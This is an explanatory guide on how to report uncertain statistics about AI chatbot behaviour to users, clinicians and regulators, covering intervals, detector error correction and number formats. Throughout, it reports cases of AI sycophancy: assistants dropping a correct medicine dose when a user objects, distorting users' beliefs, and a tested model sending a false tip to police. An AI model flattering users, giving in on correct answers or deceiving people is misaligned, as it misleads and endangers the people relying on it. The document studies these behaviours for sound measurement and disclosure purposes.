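# How to report uncertain findings about AI behaviour to the people affected

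## What the findings are and who has to read them

AI companies and outside evaluators test how AI models treat the people who use them, and publish how often a chatbot flatters its user, makes something up, or drops a correct answer when the user pushes back. These findings are uncertain, and they have to reach the people affected, including users, the clinicians who look after them, and regulators. These readers took no part in the testing and may know little statistics.

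On 9 December 2025, the Attorneys General (2025) of 42 US states and territories sent a letter with 16 demands to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The tenth demand was to notify users "promptly, clearly, and directly" after exposure to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, and a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". They also wanted safety tests before release, a warning always visible on the screen where people type, outside audits, a public log of incidents and published statistics on complaints. Four states led the group, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), and the companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit.

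The attorneys general did not say how sure a company must be before it writes to a user, or what the notice should contain. Under their definition, every false answer is a delusional output, so only the words "potentially harmful" keep ordinary factual errors out of the notices. Georgetown Law (2025) had made a very similar proposal five weeks earlier, except that it also called for specific examples in each notice.

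The letter warned of possible violations of existing state law, but no statute required companies to meet its tenth demand. Nine months later, Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer of 16 September, still found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous or deceptive model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. The existing duties are narrower. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they judge it material to investors. Every state requires notice to individuals when a breach exposes certain personal data, and California makes AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue publish how they assess risks such as loss of control. A chatbot that talks someone out of a correct medicine dose would probably trigger none of these duties. The Federal Trade Commission,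 which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company for misrepresenting its product's safety, but this power does not create a duty to report.

Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, described a bipartisan Senate bill of 24 September under which the Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. In October a White House task force told developers to immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and three federal agencies published practices for handling them. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that these practices are voluntary. By 4 December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious federal bills on the most advanced models, all still proposals. For now, anyone writing a report to users has no general legal template to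 follow.

### Four kinds of finding

The most common kind of finding is a rate over many conversations. In an invented example, the dose test, evaluators run 4,000 conversations in which an assistant gives a correct medicine dose and a scripted user objects. The assistant withdraws the dose in 62 of them. Real rates can be far lower. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, found that the exchange had actually distorted the user's view of reality in 0.048% of conversations, or 48 in 100,000. Every rate is a share of a reference class, which here is conversations. A rate per user or per week would be a different number.

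Other findings compare models or groups of users. An updated version of the assistant might withdraw the dose in 31 of 4,000 conversations, down from 62, or a single version might withdraw it more often when users write in Spanish than when they write in English.

A flag is a detector's finding that one conversation between a user and the assistant may be a case of the behaviour. The detector is usually software. The tenth demand in the letter depends on flags, because a company must decide which conversations exposed people to the behaviour before it can notify them.

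Sometimes no one can compute a rate, and experts have to judge how likely a behaviour is. Hoefer recounts an episode from July 2026 in which an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September. This is a single case, and nobody knows how many chances the model had to do the same thing, so any statement about whether it will happen again rests on the judgement of the people who reconstructed what happened.

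### Where the uncertainty comes from

If the evaluators ran the dose test again, chance alone would give them a number other than 62. They can show the size of this sampling error with an interval, a range around the estimate. For 62 in 4,000, the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 20 in 1,000. If they repeated the test many times and calculated a range each time, about 95 in every 100 of those ranges would contain the true rate. Fewer conversations make the range wider. Six cases in 400 is almost the same share, but its interval runs from about 7 to 32 in 1,000. Even finding no cases in 400 conversations is compatible with a true rate of 9 in 1,000. Very large samples have little sampling error. The interval around the 0.048% in *Who's in Charge?* runs only from 0.045% to 0.052%.

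A narrow interval can still miss the true rate, because it accounts only for sampling error. Most evaluators use a grader or detector, often another AI model, to sort thousands of transcripts, and it makes mistakes too. Suppose an assistant misleads the user in 20 of 1,000 conversations. The base rate, or how common the behaviour is overall, is then 2%. The detector catches 18 of the 20, a sensitivity of 90%. Of the other 980 conversations, it wrongly flags 49 and correctly leaves 931 unflagged, a specificity of 95%.

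| | Misled the user | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who treated all 67 flags as true cases would overstate the rate more than threefold. The interval around 67 in 1,000 runs from about 53 to 84, well above the true 20, so reporting it would not correct the error. Any single flag is more likely wrong than right, since only 18 of the 67 (27%) mark true cases. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

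Detectors also miss cases. *Who's in Charge?* warns that distortion may have occurred where the researchers detected none. If a user acts on bad advice and never mentions it afterwards, a grader will find no sign of it in the transcript.

The test also differs from ordinary use. Every user in the dose test objects, because the script includes an objection. If only one real user in ten objects, and the assistant behaves as it did in the test, the 62 cases would be spread over about 40,000 dose conversations, not 4,000. The test could just as easily underestimate the rate, since real users may argue longer and more cleverly than scripted ones. Rates also vary by subject. *Who's in Charge?* defines disempowerment potential as covering distortion of a user's beliefs, values or actions. Counting both moderate and severe cases, it reports a rate of about 8% in conversations on relationships and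 lifestyle, and lower rates in other subjects. A test built from relationship questions would be a poor guide to how the same model behaves when someone asks about a spreadsheet.

### What each reader has to decide

Users decide whether to rely on an answer or check it. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who reported more trust or more familiarity were less likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot's first answer was incorrect, but more likely to when it was correct. A report that lowers trust in all answers could therefore leave users worse off when the model is right. They need to know which kinds of answer to check.

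Clinicians need findings they can use to treat a particular patient. The attorneys general listed poisonings and hospitalisations for psychosis among the reported harms, so some affected patients have already reached a hospital. The rate across all conversations is of little use to a pharmacist whose patient has halved a dose after talking to a chatbot. She has to find out whether this dose is now wrong, and a finding helps her if she can learn from it which mistakes to look for and whether to ask other patients about chatbots.

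Regulators decide whether to intervene, and even a tiny rate may mean a large number of people. *Who's in Charge?* reports severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 76,000 a day, assuming 100 million daily conversations. Regulators sometimes act without a rate. The letter of December 2025 cited individual deaths and other reported incidents but did not estimate how often chatbots produce sycophantic or delusional outputs. Ten months later, eight states sued OpenAI over allegations that included dangerous medical advice, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*.

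### What it means to read a finding correctly

In the narrow sense, readers interpret a finding correctly when what they take from the report matches what the evaluators found. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they give readers tasks. Most experience with such tasks comes from health communication. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) defines the first five measures below. The other three follow the scheme used in *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results* (van der Mee, Schaper and colleagues, 2024). The questions apply these measures to the dose test.

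| Measure | What a study could ask or observe |
|---|---|
| Identification | With the report in view: in how many of the 4,000 conversations did the assistant withdraw the dose? |
| Recall | The same question, with the report gone |
| Contrast | Which version of the assistant withdraws the dose more often? |
| Categorisation | If the limit is 10 in 1,000, is this assistant above it? |
| Computation | How many cases would 100,000 conversations like these contain? (1,550) |
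| Perceived size | How large or small does this rate seem to you? |
| Intention | Will you check the next dose the assistant gives you? |
| Action | Does the reader check it? |

Unlike the first five measures, perceived size has no right answer, because whether 62 in 4,000 is a lot depends on what happens to the 62. Even the simple measures can be hard to tell apart. Ancker and colleagues had to merge identification with recall because many studies did not make clear whether participants could still see the number when they answered.

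Whether readers act on a warning matters most to anyone who publishes one, but researchers have studied action least. Of the 18 studies of laboratory results that van der Mee and colleagues reviewed, all measured some form of perception, three measured memory and one measured action. Sixteen of the studies used made-up results. Work on chatbots has a similar limit. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed people a screenshot of a chatbot conversation, with or without cues to how reliable the answer was, and asked them to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. The researchers also varied whether the answer was right, so they could compare the ratings with the truth. But the participants were judging a stranger's conversation and had no decision of their own to make, such as whether to take a dose.

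A reader can pass one of these tasks and still fail the next. In *How lay people understand and make sense of personalized disease risk information*, a small study, some participants remembered their percentage correctly but got the category wrong, writing "small risk" instead of the "slightly elevated risk" on their sheet. In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, a randomised trial of short tables of benefits and harms, some participants took a figure "out of 100" to mean that the researchers had studied only 100 people. Readers could easily misread "12 to 20 in 1,000" in the same way.

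A format can improve readers' knowledge of exact numbers while weakening their grasp of the gist, or the reverse. Hawley, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *The impact of the format of graphical presentation on health-related knowledge*, asked 2,412 people to imagine they had partly clogged arteries and could take one of two pills. Each person saw the risks and benefits in one of six formats. Four questions tested exact numbers, including differences between treatments, and three right answers (within two points) counted as adequate. Two questions tested the gist, meaning which pill was better or worse on a given outcome, and both answers had to be right.

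| Format | Adequate on exact numbers | Adequate on gist |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 67% | 57% |
| Icon array (a grid of symbols) | 58% | 65% |
| Pie chart | 18% | 68% |

The table was best for exact numbers and worst for the gist. The pie chart scored 11 points higher than the table on the gist but 49 points lower on the numbers, which is a bad trade for most purposes. The icon array did reasonably well on both. People with adequate gist knowledge had about three times the odds of choosing the medically better pill as people without it. For adequate knowledge of the numbers, the ratio was slightly less than two. Yet Hawley and colleagues found no significant link between any of the formats and the choice of pill, so a format that improves understanding may not improve decisions.

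The same conflict appears in the Making Numbers Meaningful review, from which Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker (2025) report 1,119 findings in 316 papers on communicating probabilities. In their editorial *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) conclude that no format is best for every outcome. Relative differences ("half as often") do more to change how effective a measure seems and what people intend to do, while absolute probabilities help people calculate more accurately. The review covered health numbers shown to patients and other lay readers and left out professional audiences, so its findings apply more safely to chatbot users than to clinicians or regulators. If they do apply, telling users that an update halves the rate of withdrawn doses would persuade more of them to install it than telling them the rate falls from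 62 to 31 in 4,000. But a regulator can't work out from "half" how many conversations are affected.

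## Stating the finding in full

No format can restore a detail that the evaluators left out. Before anyone draws an icon array or picks a word like "rare", the evaluators should write the finding down in full: which behaviour they counted, in which version of the model, as a share of what, over what period, how they measured it and what they compared it with. For the dose test, with invented details throughout, the statement could read:

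> Between 2 and 13 November 2026, version 1 of the assistant withdrew a correct medicine dose in 62 of 4,000 test conversations (1.55%; 95% interval 1.2% to 2.0%). Each conversation covered a different prescription. A scripted user asked about it, received the correct dose and objected once. Two pharmacists read every transcript and counted a withdrawal if the assistant dropped the dose or called it wrong. On the same script, version 2 withdrew the dose in 31 of 4,000 conversations (0.78%; 0.5% to 1.1%).

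The full statement of the finding is a master copy. It is too long for a notice on a phone, but the shorter versions for users, clinicians and regulators should all agree with it.

The definition of the behaviour affects the count more than people expect. The pharmacists would have found more than 62 cases if they had counted every reply that expressed doubt about the dose, and fewer if they had counted only replies that went on to recommend a dangerous dose. A journalist might describe any of the three counts as "giving in to the user". The version number is there because companies often update a model without changing its name. The second version gives readers something to compare with 1.55%.

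### Computing the interval

The observed rate p is 62/4,000, or 0.0155. Its standard error, which measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the true one, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.0155 × 0.9845/4,000) = 0.00195

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of p, from 1.2% to 1.9%. That works well enough here, but it breaks down when cases are few. With no cases in 400 conversations the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at 0%, as if the evaluators had proved that the behaviour never happens. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

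(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For the dose test, this gives (0.01598 ± 0.00386)/1.00096, or 1.21% to 1.98%, which rounds to the figures in the statement. For zero cases out of 400, it gives 0% to 0.95%.

Both formulas assume that the conversations are independent, which is why the statement includes the fact that each one used a different prescription. Suppose the evaluators had written only 200 questions and put each to the assistant 20 times. If the assistant made an error on a question once, it would probably do so again, so the 4,000 conversations would provide less information than 4,000 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.1 between repeats of a question would widen the interval to about 1.0% to 2.3%.

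Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole groups. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of items from different peer reviews were similar. The items came from reviews of 82 scientific papers, so the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement and recalculated the rate. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results. In the dose test, the evaluators would resample whole questions.

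### Choosing the reference class

The 1.55% rate applies only to conversations in which a user objects to a correct dose. If one real user in ten objects, as in the earlier example, and the assistant never withdraws a correct dose otherwise, it does so in 0.155% of conversations about doses. If one conversation in a thousand is about a dose, that is about 1.6 in every million of all conversations. All three rates are correct under these assumptions, and a company that wanted to reassure people could choose to publish the last.

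The best reference class usually contains only occasions when the behaviour could have happened. A user who is about to argue with the assistant over a dose needs the 1.55% figure. But a regulator who wants to know how many people the behaviour affects needs the share of users affected over a stated period and the number of users.

If the statement doesn't name a reference class, readers supply their own. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on 3 in 10 days with conditions like today's. The other choices were that it will rain for 30% of the time or in 30% of the region. About two-thirds of people in New York chose the meteorologists' meaning, but only a fifth to a third did in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, where the most common answer was 30% of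 the time. When people could answer in their own words, several said that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin pictured 100 clouds, 30 of them black.

Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients on Prozac that they had a 30–50% chance of developing a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would develop one. Many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters, and he learned this only when he asked them. Someone who reads that a chatbot "has a 2% chance of misleading you" could make the same mistake and expect to be misled in one conversation in fifty, when the evaluators meant that it would mislead one user in fifty.

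Later work suggests that the rain study made the public look more confused than it is. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, Marie Juanchich and Miroslav Sirota noted that the correct answer, "30% of the days like tomorrow", was awkwardly worded. The 92 Americans they asked rated it the hardest of five interpretations to understand and imagine. They then tested another 114 people with a correct answer that referred to the share of forecasts that predict rain. Of those who picked one of the listed answers, 67% got it right, compared with 53% in an earlier sample that saw the awkward wording. The misreadings also had little effect on what people said they would do. In the original study, people who chose the correct meaning said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain on average, compared with 54% for those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% for those who thought it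 referred to region.

Naming the reference class doesn't always help. In *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, Juanchich and Sirota (2016) ran two studies with 1,337 people in the UK and the US, and found that naming the reference class improved interpretation only when the forecast also specified the area. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, a review with funding from the US weather service, conclude that the public can understand probabilities but needs a clear account of the event. For the dose test, that means writing "of 4,000 conversations" and also describing what counts as a withdrawal. These studies are all about weather, which is far more familiar to people than rates of chatbot behaviour, so confusion about those rates is probably at least as common.

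Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding a sentence on what the percentage does not refer to. They didn't test this, but it is easy to do. For the dose test, the sentence could be: "This is not the share of users affected, or the share of all doses that the assistant gets wrong."

### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

Published findings are seldom this complete, even when a company is careful. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) reports that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

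The figure for messages is the smaller of the two, even though its definition is broader and includes implicit signs and thoughts without a plan. Counting messages instead of users can explain this by itself. If 10,000 users each send 30 messages a week, and 15 of them show the sign in ten messages each, then the sign appears in 0.15% of users but only 0.05% of messages (150 of 300,000). If the same 150 messages came from 150 different users, the share of messages would still be 0.05%, but the share of users would be 1.5%. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the messages are distributed among users.

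The period a figure covers matters just as much. OpenAI gives only the weekly share of users who show the sign, 0.15%. The share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people show it every week, to 52 times that, or 7.8%, if different people show it each week and the same users stay active all year.

The 0.15% also describes what users wrote, and readers could easily take it for the share of users whom ChatGPT harmed. To learn how the model behaved, they need to know how often its replies to these users fell short. For self-harm and suicide, OpenAI offers four measures:

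| What OpenAI measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in real use | GPT-5 as released on 15 August | 65% fewer fell short of the desired behaviour |
| Experts' ratings of 630 replies in challenging conversations | GPT-4o, an older model | 52% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated scores on more than 1,000 challenging conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 91% met the standard, up from 77% |
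| Reliability in challenging long conversations | Earlier models | Over 95% |

The first row comes closest to what users experience, but it has no starting rate. A 65% reduction could take the failures from 2,000 in 10,000 replies to 700, or from 20 to 7. The same gap affects the headline claim of a 65% to 80% reduction, where the 80% is for emotional reliance on the chatbot. (The next section deals with relative and absolute change.)

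The third row does give a starting rate, with failures on the test falling from 23% to 9%. But OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". It chose the long conversations in the fourth row the same way, so neither the 9% nor the 95% is an estimate of how well the model would respond to a user in distress. Readers can't work out from any of the four rows how often ChatGPT mishandled real conversations about suicide in October 2025.

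The desired behaviour is partly a matter of opinion. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so another panel might have counted a different number of failures.

### From 0.15% to a million people

OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", wording that a later section discusses. News outlets converted the percentage into a number of people. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental* (2025) combined it with a figure of 800 million weekly users, and ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) gave the result, 1.2 million. OpenAI's post contains no user count; ABC7 Bay Area explained that the 800 million came from an announcement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month.

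Both versions are correct. Few readers know how many people use ChatGPT in a week, so they can't judge the scale from the percentage alone. If they see only the count, they can't tell that more than 998 in every 1,000 users showed no such sign. The count also rises whenever the service gains users, even if the rate stays the same. In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the October 2025 rate to a newer figure of 900 million users and got 1.35 million. The increase of 150,000 people is due entirely to the larger user count. Nobody had measured the rate again for that calculation, although OpenAI had warned that its estimates might change materially.

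A statement can give both the rate and the number of people, such as "about 15 in 10,000 users in a given week, or about 1.2 million people if 800 million use ChatGPT weekly". Even this leaves out how ChatGPT replied and whether its users show these signs more often than other people do.

Some of the coverage also obscured what the figures measured. HT World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in a figure of 0.07% of weekly users, which in OpenAI's post covers only possible psychosis or mania. SiliconANGLE wrote of "a further" 0.07%, implying that these were additional people, but OpenAI notes that its categories overlap. The same article gave suicidal signs as a share of users (0.15%) and emotional attachment to the chatbot as a share of messages (0.03%). This makes attachment look five times rarer, although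 OpenAI's estimate for it is also 0.15% of users.

### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The 0.15% could be wrong. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its system has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of unsafe conversations. The company does not give the system's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the rates for mistakes.

The correction itself is simple. The observed rate is made up of the true cases that the detector catches and the other cases that it wrongly flags:

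observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This formula dates from 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for findings that rest on an AI judge. The detector in the previous section had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it flagged 67 of 1,000 conversations. The formula gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, which matches the true rate of 20 in 1,000.

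With a behaviour as rare as the one OpenAI measured, tiny changes in specificity matter enormously. The table starts from an observed 0.15% and an invented sensitivity of 90%:

| Invented specificity | True rate | People, if 800 million use the service |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.17% | 1,330,000 |
| 99.95% | 0.11% | 890,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 440,000 |
| 99.85% | 0% | 0 |

Lowering specificity from 99.95% to 99.9% adds one false flag for every 2,000 users without the sign and halves the estimate. At 99.85%, false flags would account for the entire 0.15%. Sensitivity matters much less. If it fell from 90% to 80% in the second row, the estimated true rate would rise only from 0.11% to 0.13%.

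These specificities have to be per user per week, because the observed rate is. Even if a detector wrongly flags only one conversation in 10,000, about 0.2% of users who have 20 conversations a week will have at least one false flag in a given week, assuming the mistakes are independent. That is more than the 0.15% in OpenAI's post.

Evaluators also need a very precise estimate of the specificity, which takes a lot of human labelling. Suppose people check 1,000 users without the sign and find that the detector wrongly flagged one. The estimated specificity is 99.9%, but its interval runs from 99.4% to 99.98%, so the true rate could be between zero and about 0.14%. Even with 100,000 checked users and 100 false flags, the true rate could be between about 0.03% and 0.08%. Lee and colleagues provide an interval that combines the sampling error in the test with the error in the estimated sensitivity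 and specificity. When the behaviour is rare, most of the error from those two estimates comes from the specificity, so most of the labelling should go to cases without the behaviour.

The correction assumes that the detector is reasonably good and performs as well on real conversations as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 50%, the correction divides by 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected rate.

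Detectors can also make a behaviour look rarer than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in agents that carry out transactions for customers. In one set of conversations the judge reported no defects. With sensitivity that low, we can infer almost nothing from this result about how many there were. If such a judge flagged one case in ten, the true share might be 29% to 56%. That range is rough, because the researchers measured sensitivity over patterns of defect, while the formula for estimating the true share uses sensitivity for single turns of a conversation.

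A company that knows its detector's error rates should publish them with both the observed and the corrected rate. If it doesn't know them, it can still choose an accurate verb. "Our detector flagged 0.15% of users" is true whatever the detector's specificity, but "0.15% of users showed signs of suicidal intent" may be false.

### Signs that a statement is incomplete

Anyone checking a draft can look for phrases like these, whose gaps are easy to miss because each sounds finished.

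| Phrase in the draft | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|
| "misleads users 2% of the time" | 2% of messages, conversations or users, and what counts as misleading |
| "affects 0.15% of users" | Over a week or a year, and whether "affects" describes the user's state or the model's reply |
| "reached 1.2 million people" | Out of how many users, and where that number came from |
| "failures fell by 65%" | The rates before and after, and which version came before |
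| "passed 91% of our safety tests" | How the evaluators chose the test cases |
| "we found no cases" | How many conversations they checked, and what share of true cases the detector catches |
| "1.55%, plus or minus 0.4 points" | Whether the range covers the detector's mistakes or only sampling error |

When the evaluators don't have the missing information, they should say so in the statement, for example: "We have not measured how often the detector wrongly flags conversations."

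## Choosing numbers and pictures

The full statement of the dose test gives 62 and 31 withdrawals in 4,000 conversations. Shorter reports can express the same two counts in many ways:

| Format | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 1.55% | 0.78% |
| Rate per 1,000 | about 16 in 1,000 | about 8 in 1,000 |
| "1 in X" | about 1 in 65 | about 1 in 129 |
| Success rate | kept the dose in about 984 of 1,000 | about 992 of 1,000 |
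| Icon array | 16 coloured symbols in a grid of 1,000 | 8 coloured symbols |
| Bar on an axis from 0% to 100% | 1.55% of the axis | 0.78% of the axis |
| Relative change | | half as many |
| Absolute change | | about 8 fewer per 1,000 |

All of these are accurate, allowing for rounding, but readers react to them differently. The Making Numbers Meaningful review has the fullest evidence on these differences. It concludes that no format is best for every outcome, which is too general to help someone write a notice, so the details matter.

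### How the reviewers graded the evidence

Ancker and colleagues looked for experiments up to 2020 that showed lay readers health numbers in at least two formats. They split each study into separate results, one for each combination of task, formats and outcome. Two experts then scored the credibility of every result from 1 to 10, considering its sample size, its statistics and whether the formats were comparable. The reviewers left results that scored 4 or less out of their conclusions.

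The grade for each conclusion depends on how credible the results are and how well they agree. "Strong" evidence needs at least two results, with nearly all pointing the same way and some having high credibility (7 or more). Evidence can be "moderate" if less credible results agree, or if more credible results are mixed, with some showing an effect and others showing none. A single high-credibility result counts as "weak", and results that contradict each other are "insufficient", however many there are.

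A strong grade means that the studies agree, but the effect may be small, and sometimes they agree that there is none. The reviewers also seem to grade generously in places. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, say there is strong evidence that a chance looks smaller in an icon array than as a number. Seven results showed this and five found no difference, which counts as mixed evidence under their own rules.

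Effects that come from arithmetic, such as the trouble people have with unequal denominators, probably carry over from numbers about health to numbers about AI behaviour. Effects on worry are less certain to carry over, because people may have strong feelings about cancer and none about a chatbot.

### Percentages or frequencies

Many guides treat it as settled that people understand "16 in 1,000" better than "1.6%". *Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026), a review of how doctors explain the risk of broken bones, calls frequencies "consistently easier" to understand than percentages. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009), a randomised trial about statins, also suggests that frequencies are likely to be the best way to present a treatment's effects.

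The Making Numbers Meaningful reviewers found no such general advantage. The table combines results on single rates from Ancker and colleagues with results on differences from *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025).

| What readers had to do | Which did better | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large a chance is | Neither | Strong |
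| Find or remember a single rate | Results conflict | Insufficient |
| Calculate with single rates | Results conflict | Insufficient |
| Answer questions about the difference between two rates | Percentages | Weak |
| Calculate the difference between two rates | Rates per 100 or 1,000 | Strong |

The fourth row is based on one large study of tables about drugs, by Woloshin and Schwartz, in which percentages worked better than either frequencies alone or both formats together. The last row is based on five results, four of which favoured frequencies.

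Part of the disagreement is about what "natural frequencies" means. Nguyen uses the term for any statement of the form "X out of 100 people like you". Ancker and colleagues use it only for a set of counts from one group of people, which readers use to work out how likely it is that a positive test is right. The earlier table of 1,000 conversations, with 18 true flags and 49 false ones, is an example. In some of the research Nguyen cites, doctors and children did this kind of calculation much better with frequencies. That doesn't show that "16 in 1,000" is clearer than "1.6%" when there is only one rate to understand.

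Two reasons still favour the rate per 1,000 for the dose test. Readers will want to compare the two versions, and frequencies make the subtraction easier. The rate also avoids decimals. In a large study by Witteman and colleagues, people remembered whole percentages best, and their recall worsened with each added decimal place, up to three. The reviewers grade this evidence as weak because it is a single result, although a highly credible one. Another result suggests that extra digits make a chance seem larger. Rounding 15.5 to 16 loses very little, and the full statement still gives the exact figure.

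Frequencies also have the advantage that it is hard to write "16 in 1,000" without saying 1,000 of what, while "1.55%" can easily appear on its own. A writer who uses percentages can fix this by naming the group, as in "1.55% of conversations in which the user objected".

### The trouble with "1 in X"

"1 in 65" is short and easy to say, but it makes a chance look bigger. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this as strong. In 16 results, people judged a chance to be larger, or worried about it more, when they saw it as "1 in X". Six results showed no such effect. The review found moderate or strong evidence of an influence on what people do or intend to do for only three changes: using "1 in X", adding anecdotes, and switching between gains and losses.

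Later experiments mostly agree. Pighin et al. (2023) asked people to choose between a lottery and an option of equal expected value. Fewer chose the lottery when its chance of a loss was written as "1 in X" than when the same chance was written with a larger numerator. The effect disappeared in one study when the researchers widened the gap in value between the options, so the format may matter most when the options are close in value. In *From numerical to empathy* (2025), participants judged small chances as higher, and large chances as lower, when they were written as "1 in X" rather than "X in 100". They also rated small chances higher as percentages than as "X in 100", which contradicts the first row of the table above.

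"1 in X" also gives every rate a different denominator. Four results provide strong evidence that people calculate more accurately when denominators match. The evidence that matching helps them pick the larger of two rates is weak, and one good study found no difference.

Anthropic used "1 in X" in January 2026 when it published the main results of the study behind *Who's in Charge?*. The researchers had analysed about 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated how far each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. These are the rates of severe potential:

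| Potential to distort | As published | Per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 | about 77 |
| Value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 | about 48 |
| Actions | about 1 in 6,000 | about 17 |

In the published form, the largest number belongs to the rarest problem. The step from 1,300 to 2,100 also looks much smaller than the step from 2,100 to 6,000, yet the rate falls by almost the same amount each time (29 per 100,000, then 31). And to see that the first problem is between four and five times as common as the last, readers have to divide 6,000 by 1,300. (The first rate is the 0.076% quoted earlier. It comes out as 77 and not 76 per 100,000 because of the rounding to 1,300.)

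The new form, 77 in 100,000, is easier to compare, but it may also influence how readers feel about the risk. In two experiments by Yamagishi, the numerator affected people's feelings about a risk more than the denominator did, so some readers may notice the 77 and overlook the 100,000. Later studies have had conflicting results on the effect of the denominator's size.

### Potential and confirmed harm

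The three rates measure how often conversations were of a kind that could lead someone astray, not how many people came to harm, because Anthropic's researchers could see conversations but not what happened afterwards. In a smaller group of conversations, they found signs that users had been led astray. Some users told Claude that it had opened their eyes, and others regretted sending a message it had drafted. Anthropic calls these cases "actualized" and says there is reasonable evidence for them but no confirmation. The 0.048% quoted earlier for distorted views of reality is a rate of actualized cases.

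On one of Anthropic's charts, about 56 in 1,000 conversations on healthcare and wellness had disempowerment potential, and only about 3 in 1,000 showed signs that the user had been affected. Nobody measured the rate of confirmed harm, which could be higher than 3 in 1,000 because of the undetected cases mentioned earlier, or lower because some users say they are convinced and then do nothing.

The verb in a statistic has to be as accurate as the denominator. "AI distorted the beliefs of 77 in 100,000 users" gets both wrong, because it reports potential distortion as actual distortion and counts users instead of conversations. An accurate version is: "About 77 of every 100,000 conversations had severe potential to distort what the user believed. The study did not measure how many users were harmed."

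### Anthropic's logarithmic chart

Anthropic drew its rates as bars on a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 in 10,000 conversations to all of them. Each tenfold increase takes up a quarter of the chart's width. The bar for severe potential to distort beliefs (1 in 1,300) fills about 22% of the axis, and the bar for mild potential (about 1 in 60) fills about 56%. The mild cases are roughly 22 times as common, but their bar is only two and a half times as long.

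In the dose test, the bar for version 1's 1.55% failure rate would fill 55% of the axis, and a reader who didn't notice the scale could conclude that the assistant fails more than half the time. Version 2's bar would fill 47%, so a fix that halves the failures would seem to do little.

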